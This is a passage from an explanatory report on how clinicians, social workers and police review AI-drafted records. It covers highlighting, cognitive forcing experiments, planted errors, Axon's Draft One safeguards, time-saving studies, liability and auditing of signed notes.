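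Marking text as reliable may be even riskier. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed took a high-confidence label to mean that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". In their experiment with 5,151 people, such labels had only small effects on trust and perceived accuracy, but the experiment didn't measure whether people checked less. *SpanUQ* recommends against any design that implies someone has verified the unmarked text.

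The best measurement comes from the medical students who prescribed with decision support. They caught the dangerous drug in 50.9% of scenarios without the software, but in only 22.2% when the software failed to flag that drug and warned about a safe one. The false warning may have distracted them, so the missing flag might not explain the whole drop.

None of the studies of highlighting or second checkers described here reports a matching figure for unflagged errors in drafted notes. Clinicians found more omissions with CARE, which is mildly reassuring, but most of the gain could have come from flagged omissions while they overlooked more of the unflagged ones.

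### If staff read only the flagged notes

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes and 154 of them have an omission, which is the rate in the census. The table applies the benchmark's detection and false-alarm rates to these notes.

| | Separate steps | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission, flagged | 38 | 57 |
| Complete notes, flagged | 23 | 52 |
| Notes for staff to read | 61 | 109 |
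| Notes with an omission, not flagged | 116 | 97 |
| Share of unflagged notes with an omission | 12.4% | 10.9% |

Reading only the flagged notes would save a lot of work but leave most omissions uncorrected. An unflagged note is only slightly less likely than average to have an omission (12.4% or 10.9%, compared with 15.4%).

If staff instead read all 1,000 notes without flags and corrected half of those with omissions, 77 faulty notes would remain. That is fewer than if they read only the flagged notes, even if they found every omission in them. Reading all the notes with flags could leave fewer still. If staff corrected every flagged omission and half of the rest, 58 faulty notes would remain with the separate steps and 49 with the single prompt.

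That benefit depends on staff continuing to check the unflagged notes. The flags would do more harm than good if staff found fewer than about 34% of the omissions in those notes with the separate steps, or fewer than about 21% with the single prompt. The prescribing students' task was different, but their rate of 22.2% gives an idea of how far checking might fall. At that rate, 90 faulty notes would remain with the separate steps and 76 with the single prompt, compared with 77 without any flags.

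## Requiring an action before a draft is accepted

Reviewers can ignore a flag or leave a source link unopened. Some designs therefore withhold the draft, or the button that accepts it, until the reviewer takes an action that makes them think or commit to an answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. Before anyone applied the idea to AI, doctors used it in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that interrupt snap judgements.

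### The experiment with meals

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, analysed results from 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested removing something else.

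The experiment had six conditions. One had no AI. Two gave ordinary AI help, showing the suggestion immediately, in one case with a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The other three used cognitive forcing:

- participants had to click a button to see the suggestion
- they answered first, then saw the suggestion and could revise their answer
- they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image

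| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Ordinary AI help | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with forcing and with ordinary help. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether answering first works better than waiting.

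Later papers often repeat the finding that people most disliked the designs that worked best. The evidence is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people did better with the designs they trusted less and were less keen to use. But the average ratings were close. On a five-point scale, willingness to use the system was 3.62 with the forcing designs and 3.78 with ordinary help, which is not a significant difference. People did find the forcing designs more complex.

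Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. In the half who enjoyed it more, forcing cut the share who followed the AI's wrong choice from 77% to 57%. In the other half, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that forcing mainly helps people who already do well. But the share who found the right ingredient rose sharply in both groups, from 8% to 29% in the first and from 9% to 26% in the second, so the difference in benefit may be small. Only the first group gave the forcing designs lower ratings for trust and preference, so a hospital could get the most complaints from the staff who benefit most.

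### Later tests with written text

People can go wrong in more ways when working with text than when choosing an ingredient. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 employees of a large company to answer questions about topics such as leave and travel, using an AI-drafted reply and a reference document. Four of the eight drafts contained fabrications. Depending on their group, participants had to write their own reply before seeing the draft, read the document first, or view the draft with similar source passages highlighted. Everyone did half the tasks without the extra step.

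Fabrications lowered the average quality score from 5.77 to 4.34, and none of the three steps significantly reduced this drop. With about 11 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites these results as evidence that forcing can worsen automation bias, but the results don't show that.

More worryingly, some people added the AI's wrong answer to a correct one, even when the two conflicted. One reply told an employee to use the company credit card for a personal hotel booking and, in the next sentence, to use a personal card. A doctor who has written "amlodipine 10 mg" could similarly paste that dose into the plan and leave "5 mg" in the medication list.

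Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested questions that people had to answer after seeing a draft. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans for five writing tasks and the drafts based on them. Three of the plans contained planted errors, which carried through to the drafts. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, and a third did both. A control group only clicked "Proceed".

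People asked about assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and those asked "what if" overlooked the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, so the experiment doesn't show that a question works better than a "Proceed" button. Participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, although it had the worst results.

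A regression in the same paper gives the opposite ranking, in which people asked about assumptions were less accurate than the control group. It also reverses which tasks were harder, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards.

A third experiment, *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), separated the effect of thinking first from the effect of waiting for AI help. In it, 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day working week from four source summaries. One group could ask the AI to write text for them only after stating a position and a supporting argument. A second group got this feature after the same delay as someone in the first group, regardless of what they had written. Both groups could discuss the essay with a tutor-like chatbot throughout. Other participants had full AI help immediately or none at all. Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages,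 four of which had planted errors, against the same summaries without AI help.

| | Own position first | Matched delay | AI immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writing time | 28.0 minutes | 27.6 minutes | 23.3 minutes |
| Average checking time | 17.4 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 22.2 minutes |
| Errors found and correctly classified | 44% | 45% | 38% |

People who had to state a position first checked the passages faster than people who had the AI immediately, but did not find significantly more errors. They had spent longer writing, so both groups took about the same total time.

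The delay group's results show that making people wait is a poor way to get them to think first. Of the 60 members who received the feature before submitting their essays, 38 had not yet written a position and an argument when it arrived, and 16 had written nothing. The comparison isn't perfect, because Su and colleagues recruited this group separately and a timer fault withheld the feature from 14 of its 94 members.

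*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on a task closer to clinical work, in which three forcing designs also did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Five actions a reviewer could take

A brief search found no trial of the following actions on clinical notes, though one may exist.

| Action | Example for the chest-tightness note | Evidence |
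|---|---|---|
| Writing key points first | The doctor types "10 mg, breastbone tender, father's heart attack at 60" before the draft opens | Tested on drafted replies to staff questions, with no significant benefit |
| Confirming medicines and allergies singly | The doctor approves each drug and dose separately | Proposed only; the nearest precedent comes from railways |
| Filling deliberate blanks | The draft asks for the examination findings | In use for police reports, but effect unmeasured |
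| Minimum delay | The "accept" button stays locked for 30 seconds | Tested only on other tasks, with the delay before the AI's output |
| Signed declaration | The doctor signs a statement that the note matches the visit | In use for police reports, but effect on checking unmeasured |

Writing key points first makes omissions easier to notice, because the doctor has a list to compare with the draft. A blank can also prompt the doctor to remember something the recording missed, such as the tender breastbone. But blanks work only for gaps the designer or software anticipated, and the doctor can fill them without checking any existing statement.

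Japanese train crews point at important information and call it out. According to *Who's Thinking?* (2023), this practice has cut human errors by nearly 85%. Crews have to look at something to name it, but a doctor whose draft note wrongly lists a dose as 5 mg instead of 10 mg can tick a box beside it without thinking back to the visit. An empty dose field would be closer to the railway method, because the doctor would have to recall the dose before seeing the draft's figure.

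Even if staff confirmed every medicine and allergy perfectly, more than four-fifths of the errors in the census by Fox and colleagues would remain. Correcting an item should also take no more effort than confirming it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

The right length for a delay is uncertain. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes research on pauses in AI conversations, in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and found too much burdensome. If a draft is locked for 30 seconds before it can be accepted, a doctor could use the time to check three statements or to read the next patient's file.

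Official guidance on AI scribes relies heavily on the last action, sign-off. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of such guidance, found that the documents treat verification as the central safeguard but differ on what clinicians should verify. In one document, clinicians are asked to confirm that the information is "true, accurate, and complete". A doctor can sign such a statement in a few seconds without having checked the note.

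### Safeguards in AI-drafted police reports

Police departments already use several of these actions together. Draft One, made by the body-camera supplier Axon, drafts police reports from the camera's audio. It doesn't use the video, so the draft omits silent gestures unless the officer adds them. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* includes a step for adding details before the software writes anything. This resembles writing key points first, except that the officer's details go into the draft instead of staying in a separate list for checking it.

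Axon's *Draft One vs Other Generative AI Solutions for Police Report Writing* (2024) describes the main safeguards, as do Police Magazine and the ACLU (2024), a US civil liberties group.

| Safeguard | What it does | Can anyone avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | Adds prompts such as "INSERT any additional actions taken after the warning was given" | Officers can delete them |
| Planted errors | Adds silly sentences, such as one about a flying squirrel, for the officer to remove | Each department chooses whether to use them |
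| Sign-off | Asks the officer to declare that they have reviewed and corrected the report | Axon describes it as compulsory |
| Limits on use | Excludes felonies and incidents with arrests by default | Departments can remove the limit |

The blanks are the closest thing to a required edit, but a user can get past them by deleting them. Planted errors seem to be unpopular. According to the ACLU, Axon's chief executive said of them, "We're generally getting not-great feedback".

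EFF, a US digital rights group, examined police records and Axon's manuals in 2025 and found no good way to tell whether officers edit their drafts. The draft disappears when the officer closes the window, and the log records only that the officer requested a draft and signed the declaration. Axon presents this as an advantage and offers an event history "without storing the draft itself". Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't even list the reports written with Draft One. Axon also told a Colorado department that, at least three times, a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread drafts.

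Without the drafts, outsiders can't calculate an edit rate, let alone count missed errors. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes a plan to compare drafts with submitted reports, which would show what officers change but not what they overlook. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* describes a separate plan for the software to learn each department's preferred style so that officers have less to edit. That would save work but also give officers fewer reasons to read the text closely.

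Axon argues that officers already sign reports they did not type, for example after phoning in the details. However, an officer on the phone chooses what to report, as a doctor does when dictating a note, whereas the Draft One software makes the first selection of what to include.

The available results concern only time, so they don't show whether the blanks, declarations or planted errors lead officers to catch more mistakes. Axon says the product halves the time needed to write a report, and Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026) repeats the claim. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped the product after a three-month trial because it saved no time.

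### Planted errors as a safeguard

Airport baggage screening offers a precedent for planting errors during real work. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. This measures performance and is also meant to keep screeners alert, because people tend to miss things they seldom see.

Planted errors could do the same for reviewers of drafts. At the rate in the UC Davis pilot, a doctor who reviews 20 drafts a day would see about one serious error a day, and would probably never find out if they missed it. Planting one more error a day would double that number and provide immediate feedback. The feedback may matter more, since the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues lost trust in a bad assistant only when they learned the correct answers. But a reviewer might find the planted error and stop looking for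 real ones.

The type of error also affects how easily reviewers catch it. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026), a blog post drawing on a report by FOX 13, describes a draft in which a Utah police officer turned into a frog. The officer's camera had picked up a Disney film playing in the background. Police noticed the mistake, but SmarterArticles argues that they could easily miss a more ordinary one, such as "reached into his waistband" instead of "reached toward" it.

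A planted error about a flying squirrel is as easy to spot as the frog. Officers can find it by skimming, without checking any statement against their memory, so it tests whether they have read the draft, not whether they have verified it. A wrong dose or a changed preposition would be a better test but would do more harm if it stayed in the record.

A wrong dose planted in a draft to test the reviewer could end up in the record. The software would have to remove it before filing the note, and could fail to do so if the reviewer had copied the text into another system, as some Draft One users do. Baggage screeners don't face this risk, because the planted weapon exists only on the screen.

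Suppose a hospital plants errors in 5,000 of 100,000 drafts, reviewers miss half of them, and the system that automatically removes missed errors fails once in every 1,000 cases. Two or three planted errors would then stay in patients' records. If 5,300 other drafts each contained a serious real error, and planting errors helped reviewers catch one more in every hundred, it would prevent 53 errors. Planting errors looks worthwhile on these invented figures, but nobody has shown that it helps reviewers catch more real errors, and the hospital itself would have created the planted errors that remained.

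### When the draft appears

Designers also have to decide whether reviewers see the draft during the event it records or afterwards. *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software* describes how developers at Babylon, a UK digital health company, put this choice to five GPs in or before 2022. They showed the GPs mock-ups of a live transcript with a note at the end, a note at the end only, and a note that grew during the consultation.

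All five found the live transcript distracting. They also disliked waiting until the end for the note, because they wouldn't know whether the software was capturing the important points. They strongly preferred the growing note.

Babylon built that version with two precautions. The software only added new text, so it couldn't alter a sentence the doctor had already checked, and it didn't write diagnoses or treatment advice. Five GPs then used it in about 300 real consultations over three weeks, with instructions to keep recording key information themselves. At first they ignored the generated text, but by the end all of them were copying at least some of it. They went back to writing their own notes when a consultation was difficult.

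The study recorded what the GPs preferred and did, but not how many errors they caught. A live draft lets the doctor check details with the patient, but the doctor also sees the software's version before writing their own. A proper comparison would give clinicians the same consultations with a live draft, a draft at the end, or a draft shown after they had written their own key points, and count the planted errors they missed.

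### Automatic clicks and lost time

People may learn to do all these actions without thinking. The experiments can't rule this out, because their sessions lasted about an hour at most. A question that makes someone think at first may get a reflex answer after hundreds of drafts. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that physicians already suffer from "alert fatigue", the tendency to dismiss warnings after seeing too many.

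Forcing also uses up the time that drafts save. The physicians North and colleagues followed spent about 57 seconds less on each note with a scribe. Confirming six medicines and allergies at ten seconds each would take 60 seconds. The scribe might still be worth having, since the GPs at Babylon cared more about concentrating on the patient than about saving time. But it wouldn't help a clinic fit in more appointments. In the alien puzzles, too, hurried people who answered first were less overreliant but took longer.

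Buçinca and colleagues suggest requiring an action only when it is likely to change the outcome. Ashktorab and colleagues would require one when the AI has low confidence in its answer. That rule would miss errors the AI makes with high confidence.

Choosing statements by potential harm avoids that problem, but asking about the same medicines after every visit would encourage doctors to click without thinking. The software could instead pick two or three high-risk statements at random and ask the doctor to fill in the missing dose or name. Answering would take 20 or 30 seconds, so doctors would still save some time, and the questions would be harder to answer by habit. This is only a proposal, and a trial would need to run for months to show whether doctors kept thinking about their answers.

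## Workload, responsibility and monitoring at work

Answering even two or three questions about each draft takes a reviewer 20 or 30 seconds, and the employer largely decides whether the reviewer has that time. Employers set appointment lengths, caseloads, deadlines for signing records and paid time away from patients or clients, and checking has to fit into the time left over.

Suppose a doctor has a four-hour session with 12 appointments of 15 minutes each, and spends another 30 minutes on messages and test results. That leaves 30 minutes to check 12 AI-generated notes, or two and a half minutes each. At ten seconds a statement, the doctor can check 15 statements in a 40-statement note. A thirteenth patient would reduce the time to about 70 seconds a note, enough for seven statements, and a fourteenth would leave no time. These figures are invented, but in any full schedule a small increase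 in appointments can use up most of the time for checking.

### What the time-saving studies measured

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a randomised trial of two AI scribes, which *For the record* and other reviews cite. For two months from November 2024, 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties used DAX Copilot, used Nabla or worked as usual. Nabla users' time in notes fell by 9.5% relative to the usual-care group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX users' time fell by 1.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so these averages include many notes written without one.

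The trial's main outcome was time spent in notes, and its surveys covered burnout, workload, safety, accuracy and usability. None of these measures how much physicians checked the notes. Physicians reported that the notes "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, and the paper concludes that these call for continued vigilance. Time spent in notes is a poor guide to vigilance because it would also fall if physicians checked less.

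Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, studied a much larger group at five US academic institutions. They compared how working time changed over the same period for 1,809 clinicians who received access to a scribe and 6,772 who did not. The table gives the estimated effect of having a scribe, with times per eight hours of scheduled patient appointments.

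| | All clinicians with access | Those who used the scribe in at least half of visits |
|---|---|---|
| Time on documentation | 16.0 minutes less | 27.3 minutes less |
| Total time in the record system | 13.4 minutes less | 21.3 minutes less |
| Work outside scheduled hours | No clear change | No clear change |
| Visits per week | 0.49 more | 1.02 more |

The study was not randomised, and physicians at four of the five sites chose whether to have a scribe, so other differences between the groups may explain some of the effect. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, Rotenstein also reported serving on an AI advisory board for Augmedix, which sells documentation services to doctors.

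Rotenstein and colleagues did not measure checking either. They suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved time reviewing notes for accuracy, answering messages or dealing with test results, but they did not assess this. None of the institutions required clinicians to book extra patients in return for a scribe. For a clinician with three eight-hour clinic days a week and half-hour visits (again invented figures), the results imply about 40 minutes less in the record system each week and about 15 minutes more with patients. Some, all or none of the other 25 minutes could have gone into careful checking.

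Large totals can make the time saved per person look bigger than it is. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026) cites a report that scribes saved more than 7,000 physicians at Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, nearly 16,000 hours over ten weeks. That averages under 14 minutes a week per physician. A manager who looks only at the total might plan for extra appointments that don't fit in the time saved.

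Ekstrom examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in routine use. Five systematically measured efficiency, but none systematically assessed long-term effects on clinicians' reasoning. Ekstrom calls it "an open empirical question" how automation bias works when the AI writes the whole account of a visit.

### How staff describe checking

Interviews give a better picture of what happens to the saved time, though they can't show how many errors get through. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, the Ada Lovelace Institute studied AI transcription tools at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Institute, an independent body that studies the effects of AI on society, describes the 39 interviews in the transcript of a CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in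 social care?*

Some social workers checked drafts line by line and took so long that the tool saved them no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the council's system. One social worker found that a draft described suicidal thoughts nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and removed the passage before filing the record.

Interviewees felt confident of catching AI errors, so none reported any getting into their own records. But some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. The reports about colleagues are more informative, since people can't report errors they miss.

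Parker, an associate director of the Institute, argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that employers should protect the time AI saves so that staff can use it for reviewing. Most of the social workers said they could still decide how to use that time. One team leader thought this could change if the service introduced targets, such as larger caseloads or quicker appointments.

Stephen Morgan, who directs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told a CELCIS webinar that some other areas had used the time freed by AI tools to give social workers more cases. He decided against this because staff were already too busy. Before the council adopted its tool, its frontline children and families staff were working an average of nine unpaid hours a week.

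Saved time may also go into a shorter working week. The Department for Education's *Artificial Intelligence AI in case recording*, which draws on interviews and focus groups about children's social care, reports that social workers work an average of 45 hours a week. It predicts that any net saving would shorten those hours and would not necessarily give families more time. That would help exhausted staff but leave no extra time for checking.

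*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 45 people and 16 hours of observed consultations at two general practices and two hospital clinics in the English health service. Many clinicians spent substantial time between consultations cutting irrelevant detail, rearranging the summary and adding what the scribe had missed, including drug doses. This work offset the time the scribe was meant to save. Some of the burden was outside the clinicians' control, because they wanted to adjust the instructions that shaped their drafts but changes to the main system needed testing and approval by the supplier.

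The drafts also took longer to read later. One GP needed five minutes to read what had happened at a patient's last visit, compared with 20 seconds for the GP's own brief notes. A few users found that AI summaries, unlike their own notes, did not remind them of the consultation. A clinician who leaves a day's drafts until the evening might then have little memory of the consultations to check them against.

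These accounts come from a short pilot of mainly one system, among people confident with technology. None of these people supported a full rollout at that stage. The health-service study and the social-work interviews describe effort and worry, but neither compared signed records with recordings, so they can't provide an error rate.

Evidence from other workplaces is even more limited. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* describes "many resonances" between the social-work findings and probation, but this is an impression from a neighbouring profession. Police records may not preserve the AI-generated draft, as the Draft One case showed.

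### Who should check

The person who attended the event usually does the checking, but employers can give some or all of it to someone else.

| Who checks | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The person who was present | Remembers the event, including what made no sound | Often has another patient or client waiting |
| A colleague or manager | Has not already accepted the draft | Has no memory of the event and so needs the source |
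| A dedicated editor | Has paid time for the task and can listen to the recording | Can't restore what the recording missed, and adds cost and another person with access to private conversations |

The clearest evidence for using dedicated editors predates ambient scribes. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes dictated in 2016 by 144 doctors at two US health organisations. Software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

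| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of these errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor's review | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

*For the record* gives only the first and last percentages and attributes the improvement to human review. Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who reduced the number of notes with a significant error by 106. Doctors then reduced it by another 15. This isn't evidence that doctors are worse at checking, because they roughly halved the number of errors that reached them, and those errors were probably harder to spot than the ones the transcriptionists had removed.

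Errors left in the signed notes suggest that some doctors hardly looked at them. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they left a conspicuous row of question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still had these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note described a "grown mass" instead of a "groin mass". In one case, the software dropped the instruction to take oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, only as needed, and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor restored it.

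The fall to 7.8% is a historical result and does not predict how well staff will check AI drafts today. The doctors composed the notes themselves, so the transcriptionist only had to work out what the doctor had said. Someone editing an AI draft of a recorded consultation would also have to judge which parts of the conversation belonged in the note. The dictations averaged under six minutes, while a consultation recording lasts as long as the consultation, so listening to all of it would take longer.

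Some organisations have combined ambient scribes with human editors. *For the record* cites one case where a US measure of physicians' billable work rose by 12.1%. The increase might help pay for the editors, but it doesn't show how many errors they caught.

Colleagues already share some of the work in Britain. In the study by Cresswell and colleagues, medical secretaries helped rework the scribe's output. In Dumfries and Galloway, managers do an extra review, which Morgan described as making sure that records are personal to the child or family and don't look AI-generated. A manager can judge that from the text, but would need the recording or the social worker's account to find out whether the child really said something.

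Adding a reviewer might also make the existing one less careful. The doctors who dictated notes knew that a professional had already corrected the text, which may be one reason some left the question marks in place. An employer who adds an editor should measure errors after each stage, as Zhou and colleagues did.

### What the rules require and who is liable

NHS England's detailed guidance divides duties among the reviewer, the employer and the supplier. The table combines its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, its advice for individual professionals, and a summary by SSLMCs, which represents GPs, of NHS England's June 2025 notice.

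| Who | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Know the employer's policy, then check and approve the output before anyone acts on it |
| Employer | Assess clinical safety and data protection before using the tool, train staff, and audit notes and incidents |
| Supplier | Complete the health service's technology assessment and meet any medical device rules that apply |

NHS England published a third version of its detailed guidance for technical leaders on 29 July 2026. Employers still have to decide how long a review should take.

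The June 2025 notice required any tool that summarises consultations to have at least Class 1 medical device status, the lowest-risk category. NHS England's later page, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products*, says that some tools fall outside the device rules if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Tools meant to support diagnosis or treatment are still medical devices. NHS England's guidance for organisations also lists Class 1 registration among its expectations of suppliers, so buyers need to check which conditions currently apply.

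A summarising tool can be exempt from device regulation partly because a clinician will review what it produces. If the clinician has no time to do so, patients have the protection of neither the device rules nor a proper check.

Responsibility for an error in a signed note falls first on the person who signed it. In England, the user is accountable for what enters the record, and SSLMCs adds that the organisation or clinician who deployed a non-compliant tool is liable for its use. In the United States, clinicians answer for mistakes in their notes whether or not AI wrote them, according to the news site Healthcare Dive. It reports no public malpractice cases involving AI scribes, although such cases can take years to emerge. Under ordinary legal rules, employers may also have to pay for their employees' negligence, so a doctor's signature does not necessarily protect the hospital.

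*Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (Information for Practice, 2026) summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers are fully accountable for their use of these tools despite a lack of training and guidance. Bruff found that some councils ban the tools for statutory work while others are keen to use them, and that some police forces ban them from joint meetings with social workers and children. It was unclear to him whether the social worker, the council or the company behind the model should answer for a wrong decision about someone's care that followed from an AI error.

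### What a signature can fairly cover

One objection to these arrangements is that requiring a signature moves blame to the reviewer without making checking possible. The employer controls the caseload and often decides whether to keep the recording, while the supplier controls the software. Parker argues that frontline staff may be taking on risks they can't assess. For example, a tool might make women's needs sound slightly less serious than men's. A social worker who reads one record at a time would have little chance of noticing, because the pattern appears only across many records.

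An employer who bears only part of the harm from an error may schedule too little time for checking. If signing the note makes the doctor responsible for most of that harm, the employer has even less reason to provide that time.

There is still a good case for making staff personally responsible for checking notes. Only the doctor can add what the recording missed, such as the tender breastbone. Having something at stake can also make people check more, as higher pay for correct answers did in the maze experiments. Bruff found that social workers accepted the duty to check as part of their professional ethics. If the doctor, the hospital and the supplier shared the duty without dividing it clearly, each might leave it to the others.

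People also care whether staff check the records written about them. At the CELCIS webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read about a social care assessment. Some read that a social worker took notes by hand, some that an AI tool wrote a summary and a social worker checked it, and some that the tool wrote a summary, with no mention of a check. Carers in the last group rated the process much worse on nearly every measure, including fairness and transparency. A signature implies that someone checked the summary, so it would mislead carers if nobody had time to do so.

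Responsibility alone does not ensure careful reading. The doctors signed notes with rows of question marks even though they were responsible for every word. Fear of blame can also lead clinicians to prefer longer drafts, which take longer to check. Several clinicians in the study by Cresswell and colleagues liked the scribe's extra detail because it could protect them in a legal dispute.

The two arguments are strongest for different errors. It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for signing "5 mg" if they saw the amlodipine box and had two minutes to check the draft. It is harder to blame a doctor for missing a wheeze that the interpreter never mentioned, or for an error in the fourteenth draft of a session with no time for checking. A fair test would be whether a competent reviewer could have found the error with the time and sources the employer provided. A court might not accept this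 proposed test, but it would give employers a reason to record how much time they allow.

### Audits and targets

Employers can find out whether checking works by auditing signed notes. An auditor takes a random sample and compares each note with its source, which requires the employer to keep some recordings or transcripts after sign-off. Experts quoted by Healthcare Dive recommend continuing audits after a pilot ends because a tool's accuracy can decline.

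Small audits can give false reassurance. If 2% of signed notes contain a serious error, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. When an audit finds no errors, a rough upper limit for the true rate, with 95% confidence, is

upper limit = 3 ÷ number of notes audited

If an audit of 50 notes finds no errors, the true error rate could therefore still be as high as about 6%. Lowering that limit to 2% takes 150 notes without an error. At nearly seven minutes a note, auditing 150 takes about 17 hours. A hospital might manage that for a department, but is unlikely to manage it for every doctor.

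Auditors also need the AI drafts, because the signed notes alone don't show how many errors staff corrected. Suppose one ward's drafts contain ten serious errors per 100 notes and its staff correct seven, while another ward's drafts contain three and its staff correct none. Both wards' signed notes contain three serious errors per 100, but only the first ward's staff are checking. If an update makes the second ward's tool worse, nobody there will catch the new errors.

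Edit rates are much easier to collect, and employers can use them to decide where to look. A sudden rise in unedited drafts on one ward would be a good reason to audit it. If the employer made the rate a target, it would no longer work as a warning sign, because staff could meet the target by swapping a few words in every note. Under Morgan's rule in Dumfries and Galloway, staff must edit every note and take ownership of it. The purpose is sensible, but a social worker would have to change even an accurate draft.

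Other targets have similar weaknesses. If managers require a minimum time on each note, staff can leave it open while they answer messages. If managers reward teams that report few AI errors, staff have a reason to stop reporting them. A deadline for signing is more useful, because it can make staff review notes while they still remember the visit. In the dictation study, half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for the doctor's signature, and one waited 146 days. But if staff have no time set aside for review, a same-day deadline could lead them to sign a batch of notes in a hurry at the end of the shift.

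Staff can't easily prepare for an audit that picks notes at random after they have signed them. If auditors show staff the errors they missed, the audit can also give them feedback they seldom get in daily work. But staff may hide mistakes if each one counts against them, so employers would probably learn more by separating routine audits from discipline.

An employer could also record how many drafts each reviewer checks each day and how long they have between appointments. If reviewers miss twice as many errors on the busiest days, the employer has a reason to schedule fewer appointments before blaming whoever signed the notes.
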